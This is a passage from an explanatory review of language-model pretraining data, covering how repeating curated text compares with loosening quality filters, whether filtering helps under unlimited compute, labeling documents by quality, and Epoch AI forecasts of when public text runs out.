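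A formula based on the text should also predict the value of kinds of data that weren't used to fit it. A good first test would be the 25 datasets that Magnusson and colleagues used to compare small and large models. Researchers could use each formula to score every dataset, without further training, and see how often it picks which of two datasets produces the better billion-parameter model. Small training runs already pick correctly about 80% of the time using 2% of the compute, so a text-based formula would have to come close to that accuracy to be a useful replacement.

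## When curated text runs short, should it be repeated or the filter loosened?

A filter that keeps a tenth of its pool usually leaves enough text for a small experiment, but a training run of 15 trillion tokens would need about four times as much text as DCLM-Baseline contains. The developer can repeat the curated text or loosen the filter to accept pages with lower scores. The better choice depends mainly on how quickly text loses value when it is repeated.

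### The value of a repeated token

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repeating data in more than 400 training runs, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

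Their formula assumes that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If a model reads U unique tokens once and then repeats them R more times, the number of effective tokens is

D′ = U · (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))).

The constant R* sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. After R repeats, the next repeated token is worth e^(−R/R*) of a fresh one. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4. With this value, 4 passes over a dataset are worth 3.7 times its size in fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth 10.6 times and 40 passes 15.2 times. The total cannot exceed U(1 + R*), so a repeated dataset is worth at most 16.4 times its size in fresh tokens.

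This ceiling is less certain than it looks. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted R* together with a second constant for model size, because a model far too large for its unique text gains little from its extra parameters. When they left out the second constant, R* fell to 2.9 and the ceiling to 3.9. The simpler version fitted the runs only slightly worse, explaining 74% of the variation in loss instead of 78%. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) puts the largest possible gain from repetition at between 3 and 15 times, then lowers the upper end to 5 because a factor of 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

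### A curated trillion or a pool of ten trillion

Suppose a filter keeps 1 trillion tokens from a pool of 10 trillion, with a token multiplier of three relative to the pool. The curated set's effective tokens are three times what the formula gives. The table compares training only on the curated set with training on the whole pool, using R* = 15.4.

| Training tokens | Passes over curated set | Effective tokens, curated set | Passes over pool | Effective tokens, pool |
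|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 10 | 23.4 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |
| 40 trillion | 40 | 45.5 trillion | 4 | 37.3 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 100 | 49.1 trillion | 10 | 78.1 trillion |

The pool overtakes the curated set at about 53 trillion training tokens. In this formula, a crossover always occurs when the multiplier times the retention rate is below one, as it is here (3 × 0.1 = 0.3). The curated set then has a lower ceiling than the pool, and with unlimited computation only the ceilings would matter.

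The example assumes that the multiplier stays at three however long the run is, although in the BETR experiments, larger runs favored looser filters even without repetition. It also assumes that neither dataset contains hidden duplicates, since U counts unique tokens. Finally, it assumes that curated and ordinary text lose value at the same rate when repeated, and that this rate doesn't depend on the size of the model.

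The evidence on whether better text can be repeated more often is mixed. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline all lost value at similar rates with repetition, as measured by perplexity on C4. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* found that models began to overfit FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb after about the same number of passes. But the type of text can matter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained separate models on seven sources and found that those with more predictable vocabulary did worse under heavy repetition. After 16 passes, the loss on code was well above its minimum, while the loss on books was still at its lowest. A filter that changes the mix of sources could therefore also change R*.

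### New estimates of R*

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* refitted the repetition formula to new runs on FineWeb, using models of up to a billion parameters and up to 16 passes. R* was 7.8 with ordinary weight decay and 14.0 with ten times as much. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, which discourages memorization.

The same study found a problem with the original R* estimate of 15.4. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the other constants in their loss formula from runs by Hoffmann's team. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-pass runs, which involve no repetition, while refitted constants explained 99%. With the new constants and a somewhat different selection of the original runs, R* was 23.8, or 38.7 when the fit included the correction for model size.

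The next table shows how much this matters in the example. Its last column gives the number of training tokens at which the pool overtakes the curated set.

| Source of the estimate | R* | Ceiling, in multiples of the unique text | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original runs, no correction for model size | 2.9 | 3.9 | 12 trillion |
| FineWeb, ordinary weight decay | 7.8 | 8.8 | 27 trillion |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 15.0 | 48 trillion |
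| Original runs, published value | 15.4 | 16.4 | 53 trillion |
| Original runs, refitted without the correction | 23.8 | 24.8 | 82 trillion |

The curated set is better at 10 trillion training tokens for every value of R*, but at 40 trillion the answer depends on which estimate of R* is right.

### When another pass does harm

The formula counts every repeated token as worth at least a little, so it can't describe a model that gets worse with more training. In practice, the loss on new text often starts rising after enough passes. In Chai and Xiong's main experiment, some of the repeated runs could be compared with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those ended with a higher loss.

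*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* therefore counts repeated tokens as fresh and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U.

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. The formula with this penalty explained 95% of the variation among the repeated FineWeb runs, compared with 58% for the effective-token formula. Strong weight decay lowered P by about 70%.

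The penalty depends on model size, N, so the choice between repeating and loosening now does too. In the example, the curated set's multiplier of three shrinks the data term, but repeating the set adds a penalty. With the constants for ordinary weight decay, ten passes over the curated trillion beat one pass over the pool only for models below about 25 billion parameters. At 40 trillion training tokens, that limit falls to about 3 billion. The effective-token formula with R* = 15.4 favored the curated set in both cases, at least for models small enough that the formula needs no size correction. These limits are rough because they extrapolate from a fit whose largest model had about a billion parameters.

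Chai and Xiong avoided fitted formulas where they could and compared each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average, and found that it was roughly

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24,

where D includes the repeats. That is four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. With R* = 15.4, the effective-token formula doesn't reach this point until about 25 passes. Part of the gap probably comes from training settings, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Their main experiment also used models of at most 361 million parameters.

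They found that larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of unique text is fixed. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. On ordinary web text, the best number of passes hardly changed when the unique text grew in proportion to the model.

A repeat count chosen on small models can therefore be wrong for a large one. Wang and Kanamori (2026) tested this in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens of specialized text, which made up 80% of the training mixture. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, in all twelve paired comparisons, and took half as many training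 tokens.

### Filtered image captions

Longer training has reversed the advantage of filtering in models that match images with captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million image-caption pairs and kept the roughly 10% whose captions best matched the images. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered pairs scored 7.5 percentage points higher, averaged over 18 tasks, than one trained on the unfiltered pool. The lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million examples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered pairs had seen each pair about 35 times, while the other had seen each of its pairs three or four times.

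The best cutoff changed in the same way. With another filter that also ranks pairs by how well the caption fits the image, it went from the top 10% at 32 million examples to the top 30% at 640 million.

The figure of 35 passes isn't a guide for text, because these models learn by comparing each image with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues note that with a pool ten times larger, the reversal could come much later. Their experiments still show that repetition alone can erase a filter's advantage, since the filter and the model stayed the same throughout.

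### Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline

Fang and colleagues tested this choice on text by comparing ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the pool it was filtered from, a version of RefinedWeb ten times larger. Both options used the same total number of training tokens.

Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better average scores on 22 tasks at every compute budget tested, as long as the weight decay was raised. The table shows the scores of 12.6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Runs that made more passes used fewer unique tokens.

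| Passes | Ordinary weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost to ten passes over the data. Researchers who compare a repeated curated set with fresh text at one fixed setting may therefore blame the data for a problem with the training recipe.

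The result agrees with the effective-token formula. The BETR study estimated a multiplier of about 2.6 for DCLM's filter over a similar pool. With R* = 15.4, ten passes retain 78% of the value of fresh text, so each training token is worth about two pool tokens. With R* = 2.9, the two options would be about equal.

This result is harder to reconcile with the overfitting penalty. For a run of this length and a multiplier of 2.6, the penalty formula predicts that the filtered set should lose for models above about 3 or 4 billion parameters, depending on the weight decay, but it won at 12.6 billion. One likely reason is that the penalty describes loss, while Fang and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which they found repetition damaged less obviously than perplexity. The penalty may also overstate the harm from repetition for models larger than those used to fit it.

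Fang and colleagues expect that when compute is plentiful and text is very scarce, repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times would beat repeating the more heavily filtered DCLM-Baseline many times. The worked example also predicts this.

In an earlier, smaller test, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of a web dataset that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, then trained a 4.2-billion-parameter model on it for almost two passes. That model scored higher on benchmarks than one trained on the unfiltered text. Strict deduplication left only enough text for a quarter of the run, so it required four passes, and it didn't improve scores. They recommend using filters only on noisy datasets.

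### Widening the filter

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), loosening the filter worked better than heavy repetition. The study mixed a small amount of high-quality text with much more ordinary web text, and repeated only the high-quality part. It selected the high-quality text with DCLM's classifier, using cutoffs that ranged from the top 1% of a sample (26 million tokens) to the top 20% (982 million).

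After 30 billion training tokens, the best mixture with the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best mixture with the top 1%. The top 5% gave the lowest loss at first, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens.

If the strictest version's 26 million tokens make up a tenth of a 30-billion-token run, the model trains on them about 115 times. That is far more than the ten passes in Fang's result, so this experiment doesn't contradict it. The study also measured loss on the trusted text that had defined quality for DCLM's classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can raise this kind of loss, so some of the wider filter's advantage may not come from reduced repetition.

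Sedova and colleagues also found that models tolerate more repetition when they also train on fresh text. In their experiments with scarce languages and subjects, 15 to 20 passes over the scarce text often gave the lowest loss on that kind of text. They contrast this with the usual advice to stop at about four passes, but the two numbers measure different things. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeats are almost as good as fresh text up to about four passes, and they reported useful gains up to about 16. Sedova's 15 to 20 is the number of passes that often works best when no more of the scarce text exists.

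### Repeating the best text more often

A developer can also train on the whole pool and repeat some tokens more than others. In the worked example, the pool's 10 trillion tokens include the curated trillion, which is worth 3 trillion unfiltered tokens. If the values add up, the other 9 trillion are worth 7 trillion, or about 0.78 each. A curated token starts out worth almost four times as much as a rejected one, so it should appear more often, but its advantage shrinks with each pass.

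In the best plan, the next token is worth the same whether it comes from the curated or the rejected text. After R repeats, another curated token is worth 3e^(−R/R*). With R* = 15.4, this falls to 0.78, the value of an unused rejected token, after about 21 repeats, or 22 passes. Until then, the developer should use only curated text. After that, adding the rejected text is worth more than another pass.

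| Training tokens | Passes over curated part | Passes over the rest | Effective tokens | Better of the two simple options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 10 | 0 | 23.4 trillion | 23.4 trillion |
| 40 trillion | 22.7 | 1.9 | 51.2 trillion | 45.5 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 28.7 | 7.9 | 87.6 trillion | 78.1 trillion |

At 100 trillion tokens, training on the curated set alone does much worse than the best plan, but that plan still uses each curated token more than three times as often as each rejected one. A filter's scores therefore remain useful even when its cutoff is too strict. InfoLaw's quality bands apply the same idea with finer divisions.

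Fang and colleagues tested repetition at the level of single documents. They took 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, kept its natural duplicates, and built several 138-billion-token training sets for a 7-billion-parameter model. Giving better documents more copies, up to five, gave an average score of 41.2. Using as many different documents as possible and repeating them equally gave 40.4, and leaving the text unchanged gave 34.1. The difference between the first two is small and could be noise if each score comes from a single run.

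The spacing of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same tokens the same number of times, but one version repeated each block several times in a row before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Spreading the repeats over the whole run avoids this increase.

### Nemotron-CC

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) try to get more good text out of the same web pages. They point out that DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens include only about 1 trillion unique ones after near-duplicates are removed across the whole dataset, and that FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion include only 0.2 trillion. One pass over either dataset therefore amounts to several passes over its unique text. Their own dataset has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of human-written text, plus 1.9 trillion tokens of text rewritten by language models.

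The Nvidia team got the extra text in several ways:

- They switched to a program that extracts more text from each web page, and stopped applying rule-based filters to pages that a classifier had rated highly. In a sample of 13 Common Crawl snapshots, the two changes raised the amount of high-quality text from 80 to 127 billion tokens.
- They ranked every page with three classifiers and kept its highest rank, so a page needed to impress only one of them. Two classifiers rated educational value and the third was DCLM's.
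- They kept lower-ranked pages too, and had a language model rewrite the worst ones to remove errors and clutter. They also had it turn the best pages into new formats, such as questions and answers, to get more varied text from them.

The Nemotron-CC paper compared datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with 73% from the dataset under test. The Nemotron-CC model scored 53.0% on MMLU and averaged 57.8% over ten tasks, while the DCLM model scored 53.4% and averaged 57.0%. Nemotron-CC thus added over 3 trillion unique human-written tokens without lowering average quality, though its rewritten text probably made up for some weaker pages. A model trained on a stricter selection of 1.1 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC scored 59.0% on MMLU.

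The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from a weighted version of Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its average lead across ten tasks was only half a point, nearly all of it from MMLU. Like DCLM's comparison with Llama 3, this one doesn't isolate the value of the extra unique tokens.

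The repetition formula suggests that this value was still modest at 15 trillion tokens. Repeating DCLM's one trillion unique tokens to reach 7.2 trillion would have given about 6.1 trillion effective tokens with R* = 15.4, a loss of 15%, or 5.3 trillion with R* = 7.8. The stricter selection from Nemotron-CC, repeated six or seven times, would have matched a single pass over the full dataset if each of its tokens were worth only about 1.2 tokens of the full dataset on first reading. The larger dataset's advantage appears in longer runs. If a developer trained on 40 trillion tokens from either source, and tokens from both were equally good on first reading, DCLM would supply about 15 trillion effective tokens and Nemotron-CC about 35 trillion.

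## Does filtering still help when compute is unlimited?

With a fixed compute budget, every poor token a model trains on takes the place of a better one. A developer with unlimited compute doesn't face this trade-off, because the model can be as large as needed and can train on all the text as many times as is useful. The relevant measure of a dataset is then the lowest loss it can ever give. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared datasets this way and concluded that "the best data filter is no data filter". The title alludes to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay, which argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

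### Raw text and five filters

The team took samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool of raw Common Crawl text, which hasn't had the usual light cleaning. They applied five filters to the smallest sample, including RefinedWeb's rules and the much stricter DCLM-Baseline filter. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on each version for many different lengths of time, repeating the text where necessary.

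Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough reached a lower loss with the raw sample than with any filtered version.

DCLM-Baseline's filter keeps only about 2% of raw text, so it left about 13 million of the 670 million raw tokens, very little for a model with billions of parameters. Mohri and colleagues so repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the amount the filter would keep from about 5 billion raw tokens. The 670 million raw tokens still gave a lower loss when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

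With the larger samples, they measured how long a model has to train on raw text before its loss falls below the lowest loss that a model of the same size reached with any amount of training on RefinedWeb. The table shows approximate results for a model with a billion parameters.

| Raw sample | Passes needed to overtake RefinedWeb | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion |
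| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, and a model with 80 million parameters never overtook RefinedWeb on the 10-billion-token sample. "Unlimited compute" therefore has to include unlimited model size. Filtering may still help a developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run, however long the training lasts.

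### When a pool token is worth less than one

After enough training, the raw sample had a lower loss than any of the five filtered sets, so each filter's value per pool token (its multiplier times its retention rate) was below one.

A curated token may still be worth more than a raw one. In the test with extra DCLM-Baseline text, 670 million raw tokens outperformed 100 million curated ones, so the multiplier at the limit of training was below 6.7, though it could have been five or six. But a filter that keeps 2% of its pool needs a multiplier of 50 to break even.

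The value per pool token can exceed one only if the discarded text does harm. When compute is limited, poor text does harm indirectly, by using up training time and parameters. With unlimited compute, neither is scarce, so a filter can improve the final result only by removing text that would harm even a very large model. Nait Saada and colleagues' definition of quality likewise depends on imperfect training.

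### Random strings and shuffled documents

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added either random strings or documents with shuffled word order to the raw sample. They report that more data helped regardless of its distribution if the model was large enough and trained for long enough. In one comparison, adding shuffled documents amounting to twice the original sample improved how well a model with 330 million parameters predicted ordinary web text. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together, which may be why they helped.

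Their explanation is that a large model can handle different kinds of text separately. After a few shuffled words, the model can detect that the document is shuffled and predict the rest accordingly, without changing its predictions for normal text. The team tested this by scoring only the first token, where the model has no earlier words to go by, and the advantage of adding shuffled text disappeared.

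They also worked out a simple mathematical version. Suppose that text comes in k kinds, each with its own pattern, and that a model can always tell from the input which kind it is reading. The model is linear and has rank r, which limits how many independent patterns it can learn. Its lowest possible error is

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … ,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the importance of the patterns, from largest to smallest. A pattern becomes more important as its kind of text becomes more common. If r is at least k, the model learns every pattern and only the noise remains, so junk costs nothing. If r is smaller, the model gives up the least important patterns. Useful text that makes up a small part of the pool may then lose out to common junk, and a filter helps by removing the competition.

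The calculation assumes unlimited data and a model far simpler than a transformer, but its result matches the experiments, in which filtering helped small models and not large ones. The result also depends on the model being able to recognize bad text, which is easy when the words are shuffled and much harder when the text is well written but false.

### False statements and unwanted knowledge

A model that repeatedly reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it. Mohri and colleagues analyzed this case by supposing that a large model answers a question according to the relevant text in its training data. If a share p of that text supports the right answer, filtering lowers the loss on the answer by

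−log(p + (1 − p) · w/c),

where w is the share of the wrong text that the filter keeps and c is the share of the correct text that it keeps. The filter helps only if w is smaller than c. When p is 0.93, a filter that removes every false statement lowers the loss by 0.07. When p is 0.5, it lowers the loss by 0.69. A strict filter can also make things worse. If it keeps 4% of the wrong text and only 2% of the correct text, then at p = 0.93 the loss rises by 0.07.

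To estimate p, they searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, they found 12 to 16 supporting pages for every refuting one, which puts p between 0.92 and 0.94. In world religions, they found no refuting pages.

These figures suggest that false statements do little harm on exam subjects, but the team favored subjects with rare keywords to make the search work. Rumors, health myths and conspiracy theories could have a much lower p. WRAP's large gain on TruthfulQA suggests that filtering for accuracy might still help with such misconceptions at any scale.

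Developers may also filter text to keep a model from learning about a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that as compute grew, loss on the targeted subject fell more slowly for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. On that subject, the filtered text has a compute multiplier below one that shrinks with scale.

### Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl

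DCLM's full pool has about 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times as many as the largest sample. Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute a model would need before training on the full pool gave better results than training on RefinedWeb. They got about 10³⁰ operations both when they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and when they assumed four passes over the pool.

The two estimates describe very different training runs, so their agreement is only limited reassurance. By the formula C = 6ND, the estimate based on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for about 42 passes over the pool. The estimate based on four passes implies about 170 trillion parameters.

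Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs to date at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossing would take 2,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take almost five years.

More recent figures suggest it could take longer. A newsletter post in *AI* by Parekh (2026) cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ operations, only about twice the earlier record. According to a forum post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), and a reply to it, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations.

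The fitted lines had an R² above 0.99, but each uses at most five model sizes. Some of the points were extrapolated from runs that ended before the raw text had overtaken RefinedWeb. Every run used a single machine with eight H200 processors for at most three days, which limits it to about 2 × 10²¹ operations. The estimate of 10³⁰ is about 500 million times the largest run possible under those limits. Mlodozeniec and Frei's equally good fits diverged widely when extrapolated only 300-fold.

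As a rough check, the BETR study's formula for DCLM-RefinedWeb, a lightly cleaned pool, implies that keeping about 95% of the text is best at 10³⁰ operations. A developer would therefore start to need rawer text at about the point where Mohri and colleagues expect the full pool to overtake RefinedWeb. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the data, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Duplicates, benchmarks and sparse models

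A small random sample of the web rarely includes two copies of the same page, so it contains far fewer duplicates than the full pool. If a piece of spam appears 100 times in the pool, a model that makes 42 passes will train on it 4,200 times. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their experiments can't measure how much duplicates would delay the crossing. Their pool also predates 2023 and probably contains little AI-generated text, so results may differ on newer crawls.

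Their main measure was loss, but they also tested the models on PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA (which tests reasoning about social situations). The trends on these tests were roughly the same but much noisier. The tests suit small models and provide little evidence about harder skills.

All the models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that mixtures of experts overfit sooner than dense models when trained repeatedly on the same text. Among models that used 80 million parameters per token, loss rose noticeably after 4 passes for the mixtures of experts and 8 for the dense models. At 32 passes, the dense models did better. The harm from repetition depended on the total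 number of parameters, including those not used for a given token.

Sensitivity to repetition could move the crossing in either direction. It would hurt a model trained on 42 passes over the raw pool, but it would hurt more with a small filtered dataset repeated hundreds of times. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, let mixtures of experts outperform dense models even after 64 passes, although neither matched the results from fresh text.

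Jha and colleagues also compared one pass over raw text with 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, using the same number of training tokens. The raw text produced the better model, even though the runs used only about 10¹⁸ operations. This is consistent with the estimate of 10³⁰ because the outcome depends on how much text there is relative to compute, and they kept the supply of raw text small enough to train on in full. The result also fits Fang and colleagues' finding that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over its lightly cleaned pool, since ten passes harm performance much less than 32.

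Jha and colleagues expect that a medium-strictness filter with moderate repetition would beat both of their options. At any realistic compute budget, that possibility matters more than whether raw text eventually beats RefinedWeb, because developers can loosen a filter gradually as their compute grows.

### Labeling text instead of discarding it

Another option is to keep the weaker text and label it as weaker. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each document from 1 to 5 for qualities such as writing style, expertise and accuracy. They put a label from "low" to "high" at the start of each document and trained on the labeled text in the usual way. When they used the trained model, they put a label before the question to steer the model toward the kind of text they wanted.

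The label comes before the first word and indicates what kind of text follows, so the model doesn't have to infer this from the document. In principle, a label could also help with well-written falsehoods, if the rating model can detect them.

To compare labeling with filtering, Cui and colleagues continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. They used documents with the top rating, the top two ratings or the top three, for up to eight passes. Including lower-rated documents gave better scores on two math benchmarks at the same compute, and the advantage grew with more training. With only the top-rated documents, scores began to fall beyond about 10²¹ operations, probably because the model overfit the small dataset.

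All three versions had labels, so this experiment shows the benefit of keeping more text but doesn't show that the labels were necessary. The experiment also left out the two lowest ratings, and the collection was already well curated, so even its weaker documents were much better than typical web pages.

Separate experiments tested the labels themselves. Cui and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a mixture of about 106 billion tokens and labeled only the specialized math and code in it. Labeling raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7. They report compute savings of up to 2.8-fold for the method, after counting the compute used to rate the documents.

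The evidence is weaker for web text. In continued training of an existing model, labeling the whole mixture gave an average score of 53.2, compared with 53.1 for labeling only the specialized math and code. The paper suggests that ratings of Common Crawl pages are noisier. The labels also didn't always work as intended. On two coding benchmarks, asking for "medium-low" text gave better results than asking for "high", perhaps because the few top-rated programs were long and formulaic.

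### Getting more out of the same text

The best loss a dataset can give also depends on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens of DCLM text and looked for the best way to use unlimited compute. With ordinary methods, more passes and more parameters eventually raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

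With much stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, lowered the loss further. The team expressed the benefit of these training changes as a token multiplier, although the text stayed the same.

| Training method | Estimated best loss | Token multiplier |
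|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Ensembles, with unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows extrapolate to infinitely large models. The best results the team measured give multipliers of 2.09 for a single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five. These are as large as many of the multipliers reported for filters.

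A small model can keep most of this benefit. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. Kim and colleagues had the ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on this text and the original data. The new model had a loss of 3.36 and needs an eighth of the ensemble's compute to run.

They also tested larger datasets, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to each method's results. The curves had similar exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and leveled off at similar losses (1.89 to 1.96), which suggests a roughly constant multiplier. But the fits use only four dataset sizes, so they can't rule out a small difference in the final loss, and such a difference would greatly change the multiplier in very long runs.

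Better training could postpone the point at which raw text overtakes filtered text, because the filtered dataset is smaller and benefits more from protection against overfitting. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that a weight decay of 3.2 was best for a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 200 million tokens, and the RefinedWeb version of the smallest raw sample had fewer than 100 million. The filtered datasets might therefore have done better with stronger weight decay.

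Too little weight decay might also explain why shuffled documents helped. Extra text of almost any kind makes it harder for a model to memorize the rest, so low-quality text can substitute for weight decay. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that this may be its main effect, and that synthetic text might then work better. Repeating their comparison with weight decay of up to 3.2, and with ensembles for both the raw and the filtered text, would show how much of the raw text's advantage comes from what the model learns from it.

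## Can better data postpone the exhaustion of public text?

The largest training runs may soon need more text than people have published. Forecasters date the exhaustion of public text to the year in which a single run would use the entire stock of human-written public text. After that, datasets could no longer grow by adding more of it. Better data could postpone exhaustion by making the existing text worth more or by reducing the amount a developer needs.

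### How Epoch AI's forecasts treat quality

Epoch AI has forecast twice when public text will run out, and it treated quality differently each time. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) divided text into a high-quality stock and a low-quality one. The high-quality stock held about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. They expected datasets to outgrow it before 2026, most likely in 2024, and to outgrow the low-quality stock between 2030 and 2050.

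The 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, estimates a single stock of text. By then, experiments with RefinedWeb had shown that carefully filtered web text could be better training data than curated collections, so a text's source no longer determined its quality. This raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

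The new estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which *Will we run out of data?* puts at about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At around four bytes per token, and after allowing for uncertainty in each number, the median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI then makes two adjustments:

- For quality, it assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.
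- For repetition, it multiplies the result by three to five, having lowered the upper end of Muennighoff and colleagues' estimate from 15.

The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 0.2 and 3.9, so the adjustments nearly cancel, reducing 510 trillion tokens to about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's headline figure is lower, at around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

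The forecast adjusts for quality with a retention rate rather than an effective-token multiplier. It counts pages that pass the filter in full and excludes the rest, so it treats all usable tokens as equally valuable.

The evidence for the range of 10% to 40% is thin. Epoch AI cites RefinedWeb, whose filtering step removed about 30% of the text, and a 2023 data-pruning study by Marion and colleagues. They cut Common Crawl to 20% of its original size with ordinary filters and got their best results from half of the remainder, or 10% of the original. The RefinedWeb figure alone would suggest keeping about 70%, so the range seems to be based mainly on the pruning study and on judgment.

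The right share of data to keep probably also grows with scale. The BETR formula for DCLM-RefinedWeb implies keeping about 60% of a lightly cleaned pool at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the compute at which Epoch AI expects public text to run out. If this long extrapolation is right, the usable stock at that point is about three times the central estimate.

The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in just over four years. Epoch AI's median date for reaching that point is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers could still make progress after that by enlarging their models while training on the same text. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI estimates that this could allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

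### Newer estimates and larger datasets

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, keeps the estimated stock of public text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It raises the estimated growth rate of training datasets to 2.7-fold a year and still projects that training runs could use all public text before 2030. According to the report, running out is unlikely to stop scaling, because developers can also train on images, video and synthetic data.

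The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much smaller figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and describes training sets as already approaching this limit. Epoch AI abandoned an estimate of the same size for high-quality text in 2024. Ten trillion tokens can't be a limit on useful text, since several developers have already trained on three or four times as many.

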